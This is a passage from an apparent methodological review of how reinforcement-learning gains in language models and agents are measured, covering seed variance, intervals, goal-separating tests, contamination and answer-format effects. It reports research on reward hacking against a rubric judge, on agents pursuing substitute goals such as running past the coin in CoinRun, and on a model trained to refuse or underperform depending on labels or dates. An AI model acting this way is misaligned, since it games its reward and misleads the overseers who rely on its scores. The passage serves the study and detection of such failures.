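Testing on more questions does not reduce the variation between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. The error from sampling 1,000 questions was ±3.4 points. The researchers had already spent weeks interpreting differences of less than 7.7 points between training recipes. Their seed test used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, so the figure may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

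To reduce hacking in reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues hid a random subset of the rubric from the judge's score at each step. Their largest reported gain on the medical questions was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model with about half the criteria hidden: 26.2%, against 23.2% with the full rubric. A second run of the same configuration averaged 23.1%, slightly below the full-rubric score. They also compared hiding criteria one at a time with hiding similar criteria together. Grouping scored 2.8 points higher in the later pair of runs but 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair. The gains of up to 7 points on scientific questions are larger than this variation, but each comes from a single run per configuration.

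### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose developers want to compare two training methods with *n* seeds each. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). To detect a true difference Δ reliably, that error must be small enough for Δ to equal *z*_α/2 + *z*_β standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)²σ²/Δ².

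Here *z*_α/2 is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of reporting a false difference, and *z*_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With σ = 5 points, roughly what Verma measured, the formula becomes about 392/Δ². Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. When a method is compared with a fixed starting model, only the method's results vary between seeds, so it needs half as many runs, or 8, 22 and 50 for the same three gains.

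By the same formula, with three seeds per method, as in a typical report, and the same σ, developers can reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more. Tu and colleagues propose a standard that requires at least three seeds, which is a sensible minimum for exposing large variation but far too few to establish a gain of two or three points.

The σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation between independent runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the error from sampling questions. Estimating σ itself requires multiple runs. Based on the three Greek scores, and assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ is about 2.3 to 28 points, so any seed count calculated from them is a rough guess.

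Developers can also try to reduce σ. Verma found that results varied about a third as much between seeds when training used 4-bit weights instead of the standard 16-bit weights. Since *n* depends on σ², the number of seeds needed for one comparison fell from 56 to about 7.

### Averages, intervals and failed runs

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two intervals for summarizing several runs. A *confidence interval* estimates the average score over all possible seeds, and it shrinks towards zero width as runs accumulate. A *tolerance interval* covers a stated share of individual agents, for example 90% of them with 95% confidence, and with more runs it approaches the true spread of their scores. A developer who will train the system again and deploy the resulting agent needs to know that spread. Estimating it takes many runs.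 If the interval extends from the worst observed score to the best, covering 90% of agents with 95% confidence requires at least 46 runs.

The standard confidence interval for an average is *M* ± *t*·*s*/√*n*, where *M* is the mean score, *s* the observed standard deviation, *n* the number of runs and *t* a multiplier that depends on *n*. For a 95% interval, *t* is 4.30 with three runs and 2.26 with ten. If *s* is 5 points, the interval is ±12.4 points with three runs and ±3.6 with ten. This assumes that scores are roughly normal. The *bootstrap* avoids that assumption. It draws *n* scores with replacement from the *n* observed ones and averages them, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

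Neither method can account for a kind of failure that has not occurred in the runs. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on a simple navigation task where about 5% of runs ended very badly. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60% chance of including no such failure (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In their example, all ten runs went well, and most of the intervals they calculated missed the true average. They needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 to estimate the average well.

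*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulated robot tasks that run fast enough to allow 20 seeds. Averaged over tasks and algorithms, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs had happened to agree. The researchers could not have known this from those three runs alone.

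Researchers often test an algorithm on many tasks and report one overall number. An average can depend mostly on a few tasks with very high scores, while a median would not change if nearly half the tasks scored zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the *interquartile mean*, which pools all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It estimates the uncertainty with a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each task so that every task keeps its weight. It also recommends plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which shows where one algorithm does better or worse than another.

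"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested the interquartile mean and bootstrap confidence intervals using 100 runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games. Reliable comparisons of medians needed 50 to 100 runs per game, but most published results used three or five. The interquartile mean had much narrower intervals than the median. Bootstrap intervals were accurate from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

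Patterson and colleagues object that discarding the lowest quarter can hide the failures that matter. In one of their tasks, a few DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode, and an interquartile mean over seeds would leave all of them out. They argue that the interquartile mean works better across a collection of tasks, where some are trivial and others nearly impossible for every algorithm. A package that reports an interquartile mean should therefore also include the worst runs.

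### Fresh seeds for the reported result

Developers usually try many settings, keep the best and report its score. Even when reported honestly, this score overstates performance because it is partly due to luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good, the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, and each setting gets three runs. The highest of the ten averages exceeds the true value by about 4.4 points on average. With 100 settings, the excess is about 7.2 points.

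Developers can fix this by choosing the settings with one group of seeds, rerunning those settings with new seeds, and reporting only the new results. Patterson and colleagues call this two-stage approach a reasonable place to start. It gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen settings, but the estimate doesn't account for the chance that different tuning seeds would have led to different settings. To include that uncertainty, developers would have to repeat the whole process, including tuning, and report the spread of the results. If that isn't practical, they should at least record how many settings they tried.

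The same rule applies to both sides of a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues found that the algorithm CURL appeared better than DER on the Atari games largely because CURL's developers had reported scores under a more favourable protocol involving a maximum. Under the same protocol, DER scored far higher than CURL. Fixing the seed in advance helps others repeat a particular run, but does not show whether the method works with other seeds.

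### The cost of certainty and the single run

Recommendations for the number of seeds go as high as 100. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small environments, about 334,000 times for each pair of algorithm and environment, to closely approximate the true distribution of scores. They then drew small samples from these runs and counted how often 95% bootstrap intervals missed the right answer. The intervals became reliable at between 10 and 100 seeds per pair, depending on how the researchers weighted the environments. They conclude that at least 100 seeds are necessary, which would require 20 to 50 times as much computation as typical studies use.

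This result differs from Agarwal and colleagues' ten runs partly because the two studies applied different tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked intervals for the interquartile mean and the median of one algorithm at a time. Jordan and colleagues used the mean, which is sensitive to rare bad runs, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. Ten runs per task may be enough for a robust summary over many tasks, but not for ranking several similar algorithms when failures matter.

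For a large language model, even ten runs may be impractical. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for the model's earlier training on text. At that scale, comparing two methods with 16 seeds each would take 3.2 million GPU hours, and running one method with 100 seeds would take nearly four times as much computation as the earlier training. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely less on rankings and more on controlled experiments that test why an algorithm works, which can be informative at any budget.

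A single run can still support a claim about the checkpoint it produced, because variation between seeds does not affect how well that fixed checkpoint performs. The smaller *Tulu 3* model scored 87.6% on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, with a sampling error of about ±1.8 points. Its gain of 3.3 points over the starting model is larger than the choice of questions would readily explain. But the run does not establish that training again with another seed would bring a similar gain, so it is not enough to support a claim that the method adds three points or beats another method by three points.

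One run can also show that something is possible. Yang and colleagues needed only one run to show that a rubric score can rise while a stronger judge's score falls, although they would need many to say how often this happens. Verma argues that a single run contains enough repetition to give a useful error bar for some measurements, such as a system's speed over many batches. Verma does not extend this to small accuracy gains or to claims of stable training, and withdrew an earlier claim that 4-bit training matched the quality of 16-bit training because it was based on one seed.

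A single-run report should name the checkpoint, give the number of test questions and the resulting error, and state that the variation between seeds is unknown. It should also say how many other runs the developers started and why they set those runs aside. If a later run gives a different score, a run manifest, which records software versions and settings, can help the developers check whether the seed or a changed library is responsible.

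## Held-out tests that separate the intended goal from its substitutes

With enough test questions, developers can measure a checkpoint's score to within a point or two, but a precise score can still come from the wrong goal. Whether a held-out test can reveal this depends on the tasks in it. There are three kinds of test:

- A *same-distribution test* contains new tasks made in the same way as the training tasks, such as fresh levels from the same game generator. It shows whether the agent merely memorized particular tasks.
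- A *shifted test* contains harder or different tasks, such as larger mazes or longer sums. It shows how far the agent's skill extends.
- A *goal-separating test* contains tasks on which the intended goal and a named substitute demand different actions. It shows which of the two the agent follows.

Only goal-separating tests give evidence about the agent's reasons, because on other tasks the intended goal and its substitute can lead to the same behaviour. A shifted test sometimes separates the goals by luck, as the longer episodes did for the shield collector when the monsters ran out. But passing a shifted test is evidence about the goal only if the developers know that the two goals lead to different behaviour under that shift.

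Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the distinction exact. In one of their mazes, a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top left corner, and the substitute goal is to reach the corner. Write *V*_true(π, θ) and *V*_sub(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ under the true goal and the substitute. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

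argmax_π *V*_sub(π, θ) ⊆ argmax_π *V*_true(π, θ),

which means that every best policy for the substitute is also a best policy for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some best policy for the substitute falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen margin. Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

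A few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels is distinguishing. A policy that always follows the substitute loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.01, which variation between seeds can easily hide. A same-distribution test has the same mix of levels, so it has the same weakness unless the developers report the distinguishing levels separately.

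### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known goal-separating test uses CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent sees the screen as pixels, starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns the only reward, which is 10. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same actions. It then tested them on levels with the coin at a random accessible place. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

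The researchers measured capability failures on levels like those in training, and goal failures on levels with a moved coin. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. In a goal failure, it misses the coin but still reaches the end. If they had counted the two together, an agent killed by an enemy halfway through a level would have counted as evidence about its goal.

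They also trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in a larger share of the training levels each time. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal failures, and larger shares reduced them further. The share needed varies between tasks. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In a similar maze, where the cheese normally lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The researchers also scored the agents on the substitute goal. The failing agents earned high returns on it in the distinguishing levels, so they could still navigate the mazes.

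The agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right, since both goals fit the CoinRun training levels. The researchers tested this with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, but this one continued through it all 114 times it reached it. Even so, the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Developers therefore can't infer the policy's goal from the critic's estimates.

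### Success by accident

An agent that runs right will often hit a randomly placed coin on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence that the agent was after the coin, because a baseline agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50%.

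The difference of 3.63 points is too large to be sampling error, which is about ±0.4 points for each agent. But it is poor evidence that the coin attracted the standard agent, because that agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues therefore examined its behaviour directly. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

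A better baseline would be an equally skilled agent whose actions don't depend on the coin. The original CoinRun study used a similar baseline by working out how often a policy that ignores the coin would touch it by accident. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

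A baseline also helps developers choose test levels. Suppose an agent that follows the coin would get it in 95% of the changed levels. If an agent that always runs right gets it in 55.5%, each success multiplies the odds in favour of coin-following by 0.95/0.555, or about 1.7. If the developers keep only levels where running right leads to the coin 5% of the time, each success multiplies the odds by 19. On unchanged levels, where both agents do equally well, the factor is 1, so running more of them doesn't help distinguish the agents.

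### Designing a test

Developers can follow the same procedure for other tasks. They list substitute goals that fit the training data, find a case where each substitute diverges from the intended goal, write down what the agent would do under each goal, and then run the agent on those cases. The table applies this procedure to CoinRun and to two examples from Shah and colleagues. In the arithmetic example, a language model learned the task from ten worked dialogues in its prompt, without reinforcement learning.

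| What the agent learned from | Substitute | Changed case | Prediction under the intended goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game levels with a coin at the right-hand end | Go right | The coin is elsewhere | It goes to the coin | It usually runs past the coin |
| Visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, with an expert partner to copy | Follow the partner | The partner uses a wrong order | It stops following after a penalty | It keeps following and collects more penalties |
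| Evaluating sums with two unknowns by asking the user for their values | Ask at least one question before answering | The sum has no unknowns | It answers at once | It asks questions such as "What's 6?" |

Anything that stayed constant in training, such as a position, a colour or the number of unknowns, is a good candidate for a substitute. Substitutes can also come from earlier stages of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in one or two stages to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then had them choose between objects in 276 different pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent, since scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the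 others.

Developers can't easily guess which substitute an agent has learned. Brown and Young found that shape tended to matter more than colour. But *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in one maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. That maze also illustrates why it helps to write down predictions before testing. The training reward doesn't settle whether the gem or the red line is correct, so developers who decide afterwards can interpret either choice as a success.

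If the agent fails, the developers also have to check whether it was capable of the intended task in the changed case. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable if it can learn the task there with a little tuning.

The procedure tests only the substitutes that somebody thought of. An agent that passes the moved-coin test might be heading for any small object that stands out from the background. Automated search can help a little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels found by programs that search for where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This search doesn't require knowing the substitute. In the corner maze, the training prevented the failure when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. Developers could use the same search to find test cases, but it requires a reward that is correct even on unusual levels, and it can't find distinguishing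 levels if its generator never produces any. Like more varied training, it may also miss reward-seeking.

### Tests of language-model agents

For a language model, the feature that stayed constant in training may be a few characters in the prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to use a search tool and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, which search helps answer, and half were mathematical. In one run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a label from a web index. The researchers then gave the agent mathematics problems, each once with the tag and once without. Since the two versions were otherwise the same, any consistent difference in how often the agent searched came from the tag.

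On GSM8K, the agent's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test of final answers would barely have shown the change. For an agent trained without tags, the tag raised the search rate by only 1.4 points, so most of the effect came from training.

The researchers also used an instruction about answer format as a cue and varied how reliably it appeared with factual questions. When it appeared only on factual questions, it raised the search rate on a harder set of mathematics problems by 21.7 points. The effect fell to 11.7 points when 20% of the questions with the cue were mathematical, and vanished at 30%. CoinRun agents had improved greatly with 2% of exceptions, which also suggests that no single threshold suits every task. Each condition had only one seed, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

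Programming-related tags attached to the mathematics questions caused few needless Python calls on factual questions. During training, the agent had improved steadily on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts form only for tools the agent has learned to use well. If they are right, an early checkpoint may pass a goal-separating test only because it has not yet learned to use the tool well, so developers should repeat the test as training continues.

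In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a more extreme case. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, accuracy on held-out A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and a same-distribution test would have shown only this improvement. Accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Both results are averages over five seeds.

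Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built this split into the model, so their result doesn't show how often training produces one on its own. It does show that a label irrelevant to the task can determine whether the model does the task at all. In a related experiment that used years as labels, training on tasks from 2025 led the model to underperform on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Goal-separating tests for language models should therefore vary labels, dates and other signs of where a task comes from, even when these seem irrelevant.

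### When a test is not held out

A test stops being held out when developers use its scores to choose settings or checkpoints, or when they fix a failure by adding the test's cases to the training set. Once an agent has trained on levels with a moved coin, more such levels only test it on its training distribution, and the developers need a new case where the intended goal and its substitutes diverge. Armstrong and colleagues report that an improved agent got the coin in 71.70% of the changed levels. But this agent had explored and trained on levels of that kind, using a reward function that a person could select from two candidates it had inferred. Its score is evidence that the method can adapt an agent to a known change, but much weaker evidence about changes the agent hasn't trained on.

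A language model may have been trained on the test problems before reinforcement learning began, which is called *contamination*. Pretraining uses a large part of the web, including many benchmark problems with their solutions. The model can then recall a stored answer as a substitute for working it out, and both methods earn full marks on an old problem.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test for contamination by giving a model the first 60% of each problem, letting it continue with the most probable token at each step, and counting how often it reproduces the remaining 40% exactly. On MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.60% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B only 3.80%. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, against 2.4% for Llama. One problem asks how many whole numbers *n*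 greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, which did not mention 2²⁴, the related model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7.

This probe also needs a baseline, because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.67% of the problems and Llama completed 10.00%. Given 60%, neither model completed any. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen model completed 20% of the problems (6 of 30) when given 60% of each, and Llama completed none. Both models scored zero on a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025 when given 60% of each problem.

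A low score on the probe doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated, since a model may have learned the answers from paraphrased versions of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed only 0.37% of the problems in MinervaMath, another benchmark. Yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats MinervaMath as contaminated because training with random or incorrect rewards changed the model's accuracy on it so much. Either the probe missed the contamination or the change had another cause, such as learning the expected answer format. Yan and colleagues also used the probe on other models and found the same signs of memorization in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo models.

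The surest remedy is to test on problems that did not exist when the starting model was trained. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. With the standard chat format, the Qwen2.5 models became gradually less accurate as the number of steps increased, as expected if they calculate their answers rather than recall them.

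Generated problems are plentiful and new, but these cover only arithmetic, and their newness helps distinguish only recall from calculation, not other pairs of goals. Problems written by people can cover more topics, but the sets are often small. On the 100 problems of LiveMathBench, the sampling error at 50% accuracy is about ±10 points. Human-written problems may also end up in the training data of the next starting model once they are published. An evidence package should therefore give each test's publication date and the date at which the starting model's training data ends.

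## Measuring the gain over the starting model

Even on a fresh and well-designed test, a trained model's score includes what the starting model could already do. To measure what training added, developers subtract the starting model's score from the trained model's, so an error in either score can distort the result. If a test underestimates both models by 10 points, the measured gain is still correct, but if it underestimates only the starting model by 10 points, the measured gain is 10 points too large. Tests tend to underestimate the starting model more because training adapts the trained model to the prompt and answer format that the test then uses.

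### One set of outputs, two scores

To score a written response, an evaluation program first uses an *answer extractor* to find the final answer in it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a gain can come from the extractor alone. Lyu took released models trained with RLVR, mostly on mathematics, and gave them and their starting models multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Lyu then scored the same outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with a fixed extractor that accepts a stated answer either in ordinary text or inside a box made with a LaTeX command.

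One question asked for a runner's average speed. The starting model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model ended with a boxed B. Both answers were right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marked the starting model's wrong.

Write *h* for the public extractor, ω for the fixed one, and acc for the accuracy a model gets under an extractor. The reported gain and the fixed-extractor gain are

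*g*_rep = acc(trained, *h*) − acc(starting, *h*),
*g*_fix = acc(trained, ω) − acc(starting, ω).

The *format gain* is *D* = *g*_rep − *g*_fix, and the *format share* is *D*/*g*_rep. For one pair of models on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the reported gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor, but the gain was only 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain was 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

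Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's outputs but in only 7 of the trained model's. A more permissive extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, and the whole gain measured with it was 1.0 point.

Lyu pooled 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The average reported gain was 22.5 points and the average fixed-extractor gain was 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. This share is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, which prevents comparisons with tiny gains from dominating. It was still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for the answer in a box, because the trained models followed that instruction more often than the starting models.

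Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the result could come from how it was written. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written them or which answer was correct, and a third settled disagreements. These readings gave a format share of 77%. They included some answers that the fixed extractor had missed, and those answers were more often correct when they came from the trained models. The sample is too small to establish a difference between 77% and 82%, and no person has checked the readings.

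The format share was only 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%) in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. That pair's starting model supplied a box in 99.2% of its outputs when asked for one, compared with 42.2% for the starting models in the main result. A single pair isn't enough to tell whether the size, the recipe or the starting model made the difference.

The 82% also does not apply directly to published results. Lyu used new prompts, and nearly all of the pooled gain came from extractors that check the box first. The share was 56% for the extractor that also reads letters in the text. But at least 13 of the 17 published results in Lyu's survey relied on extracting an answer from generated text, so they could contain the same error.

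Format gains can also occur in the subject the model trained on. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored mathematics answers twice, once requiring the trained answer format (strict) and once ignoring it (lenient). A short training run raised a small model's strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed its lenient accuracy much less. Another 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the answers themselves. A format gain can be useful, for example if other software has to read the answers, but it doesn't support a claim of better reasoning.

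### Unequal budgets and prompts

Even with a fair extractor, the comparison is unfair if one model gets more attempts. Tu and colleagues describe reports that allow the trained model several attempts per problem and the starting model only one or a few. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt scores 30% with one attempt per problem, but 94% with eight if a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. Comparing those two scores would show a 64-point gain even though the model hadn't changed.

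Tu and colleagues re-evaluated seven published models with matched budgets and a shared scoring program, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. One model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, while another model's score on a different competition rose from 79.3% to 85.7%. The study tested only trained models, so it doesn't show how much their gains would shrink. But because a change of setup can move a score by 15 points, taking the starting model's score from one paper and the trained model's from another can misstate the gain.

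The prompt can have a large effect on the measured gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model habitually began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the starting model to begin with that word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the gain from training.

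In the 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, some of which reported gains from random rewards. In most of them, the reported score for the starting model was well below the figure in its official release or in a standardized evaluation. In several, the trained model did worse than the properly evaluated starting model. The essay attributes the low baselines to poor answer parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short output limits and prompts without worked examples.

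Some of the official scores did use worked examples, while the trained models had none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't entirely fair, but reply that if training is credited with improving reasoning, it should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. Testing both models with identical settings shows what changed in the conditions the developers chose. Giving the starting model its own best prompt shows whether training achieved more than better prompting would have. An evidence package should report both comparisons, and the developers should spend as much effort on the trained model's prompt as on the starting model's.

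### Abstentions that become guesses

Most tests score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so a model can raise its score by guessing. Suppose a starting model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right. After training, it gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right. Its score rises from 45% to 55%, but its wrong answers increase from 15 to 45.

Tu and colleagues therefore ask for the number of unanswered questions, accuracy on the questions that both models attempted, and a measure of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a set of factual questions, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, left 81. Accuracy on the questions both attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so guessing doesn't explain the whole gain. Accuracy on the newly attempted questions was modest.

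Developers also have to choose the right starting model for this comparison. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 questions unanswered. It left 102 unanswered after supervised training on another model's reasoning, and 103 after the reinforcement learning that followed. Anyone comparing only the first and last models would credit reinforcement learning with a reduction that came entirely from supervised training.

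Tu and colleagues count a question as unanswered if their program can't extract an answer, so a change of format can look like a change in how often the model tries to answer. In one of Lyu's pilot tests, the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the starting model's outputs and 24% of the trained model's. Among the outputs where it found an answer, the two models were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Somebody has to read the other outputs to tell whether they were refusals, unfinished calculations or answers in an unexpected form.

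### Measuring reliability and reach with pass@k

Even when the comparison is fair, a gain may mean either that the trained model more reliably solves problems the starting model solved occasionally, or that it solves problems the starting model could not. The usual way to distinguish the two is to measure *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem succeeds.

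Developers estimate it by sampling *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the *c* correct ones. For each problem,

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 3.1% and pass@8 is 23.6%. The score for a test is the average over its problems. Putting the observed success rate *c*/*n* into 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ would give 22.4% for pass@8, and this shortcut is too low on average.

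Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, call a gain an *efficiency improvement* if the starting and trained models can both solve a problem but the trained model does so more often. They call it a *capability expansion* if the trained model solves a problem that the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts. For agents that use tools, they use the measure PASS@(*k*, *T*), where *k* is the number of attempts and *T* is the limit on rounds of interaction in each attempt. Some questions need several rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director and then search for the director's nationality.

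No finite test can establish a capability expansion in this strict sense. If a model fails 64 times out of 64, its success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. When *k* is large, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would give a pass@256 of about 23%. Tu and colleagues mention a stricter version of pass@*k* that also requires valid reasoning. Gains from training often look larger on this measure.

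### Does training add ability or draw it out?

Several experiments on mathematics suggest that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the starting model already has. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The "before" result came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. When they instead sampled 64 answers per problem from the starting model, it solved all 29 at least once. Its pass@1 on these problems was 23.5%, and its pass@8 was 78%. Training had therefore made correct solutions more likely on problems the starting model could already solve.

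The AIME problems in Zhang and colleagues' study were much harder, but the pattern was similar. In a larger run, training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the starting model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. A user who takes the first answer still benefits from training, since accuracy on that answer nearly doubled.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that pass@1024, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, often fell after training, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the starting model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the mathematics training data reversed the direction of the change on one coding test.

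Pass@1024 can rise without the model gaining any new ability. If training raises a problem's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, its pass@1024 goes from about 10% to 87%, even though the starting model could already solve it. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower coverage. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16 samples for the same question. Some of those strategies may have been too rare in the starting model to appear in 16 samples.

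The best case that training expands what a model can solve comes from agents that use tools. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, then gave the trained agent and the starting model 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the trained agent solved 81 and the starting model solved 77. The trained agent did slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), so the gain did not come from greater reliability.

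The evidence for expansion is still weak. The trained agent gained five questions over the starting model and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training, it gained three and lost three. The evidence of an advantage over supervised fine-tuning is stronger. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems solved only 73 questions. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning shifted probability towards the starting model's more successful strategies.

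Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents kept their lead over the starting models on four interactive benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. The lead shrank when the agents had fewer turns, and on some tasks it reversed. When both models chose a single action in the same situation, the trained model's action was better in fewer than half of the situations. The trained model did better after mistakes. When both models continued from just after a deliberate error, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

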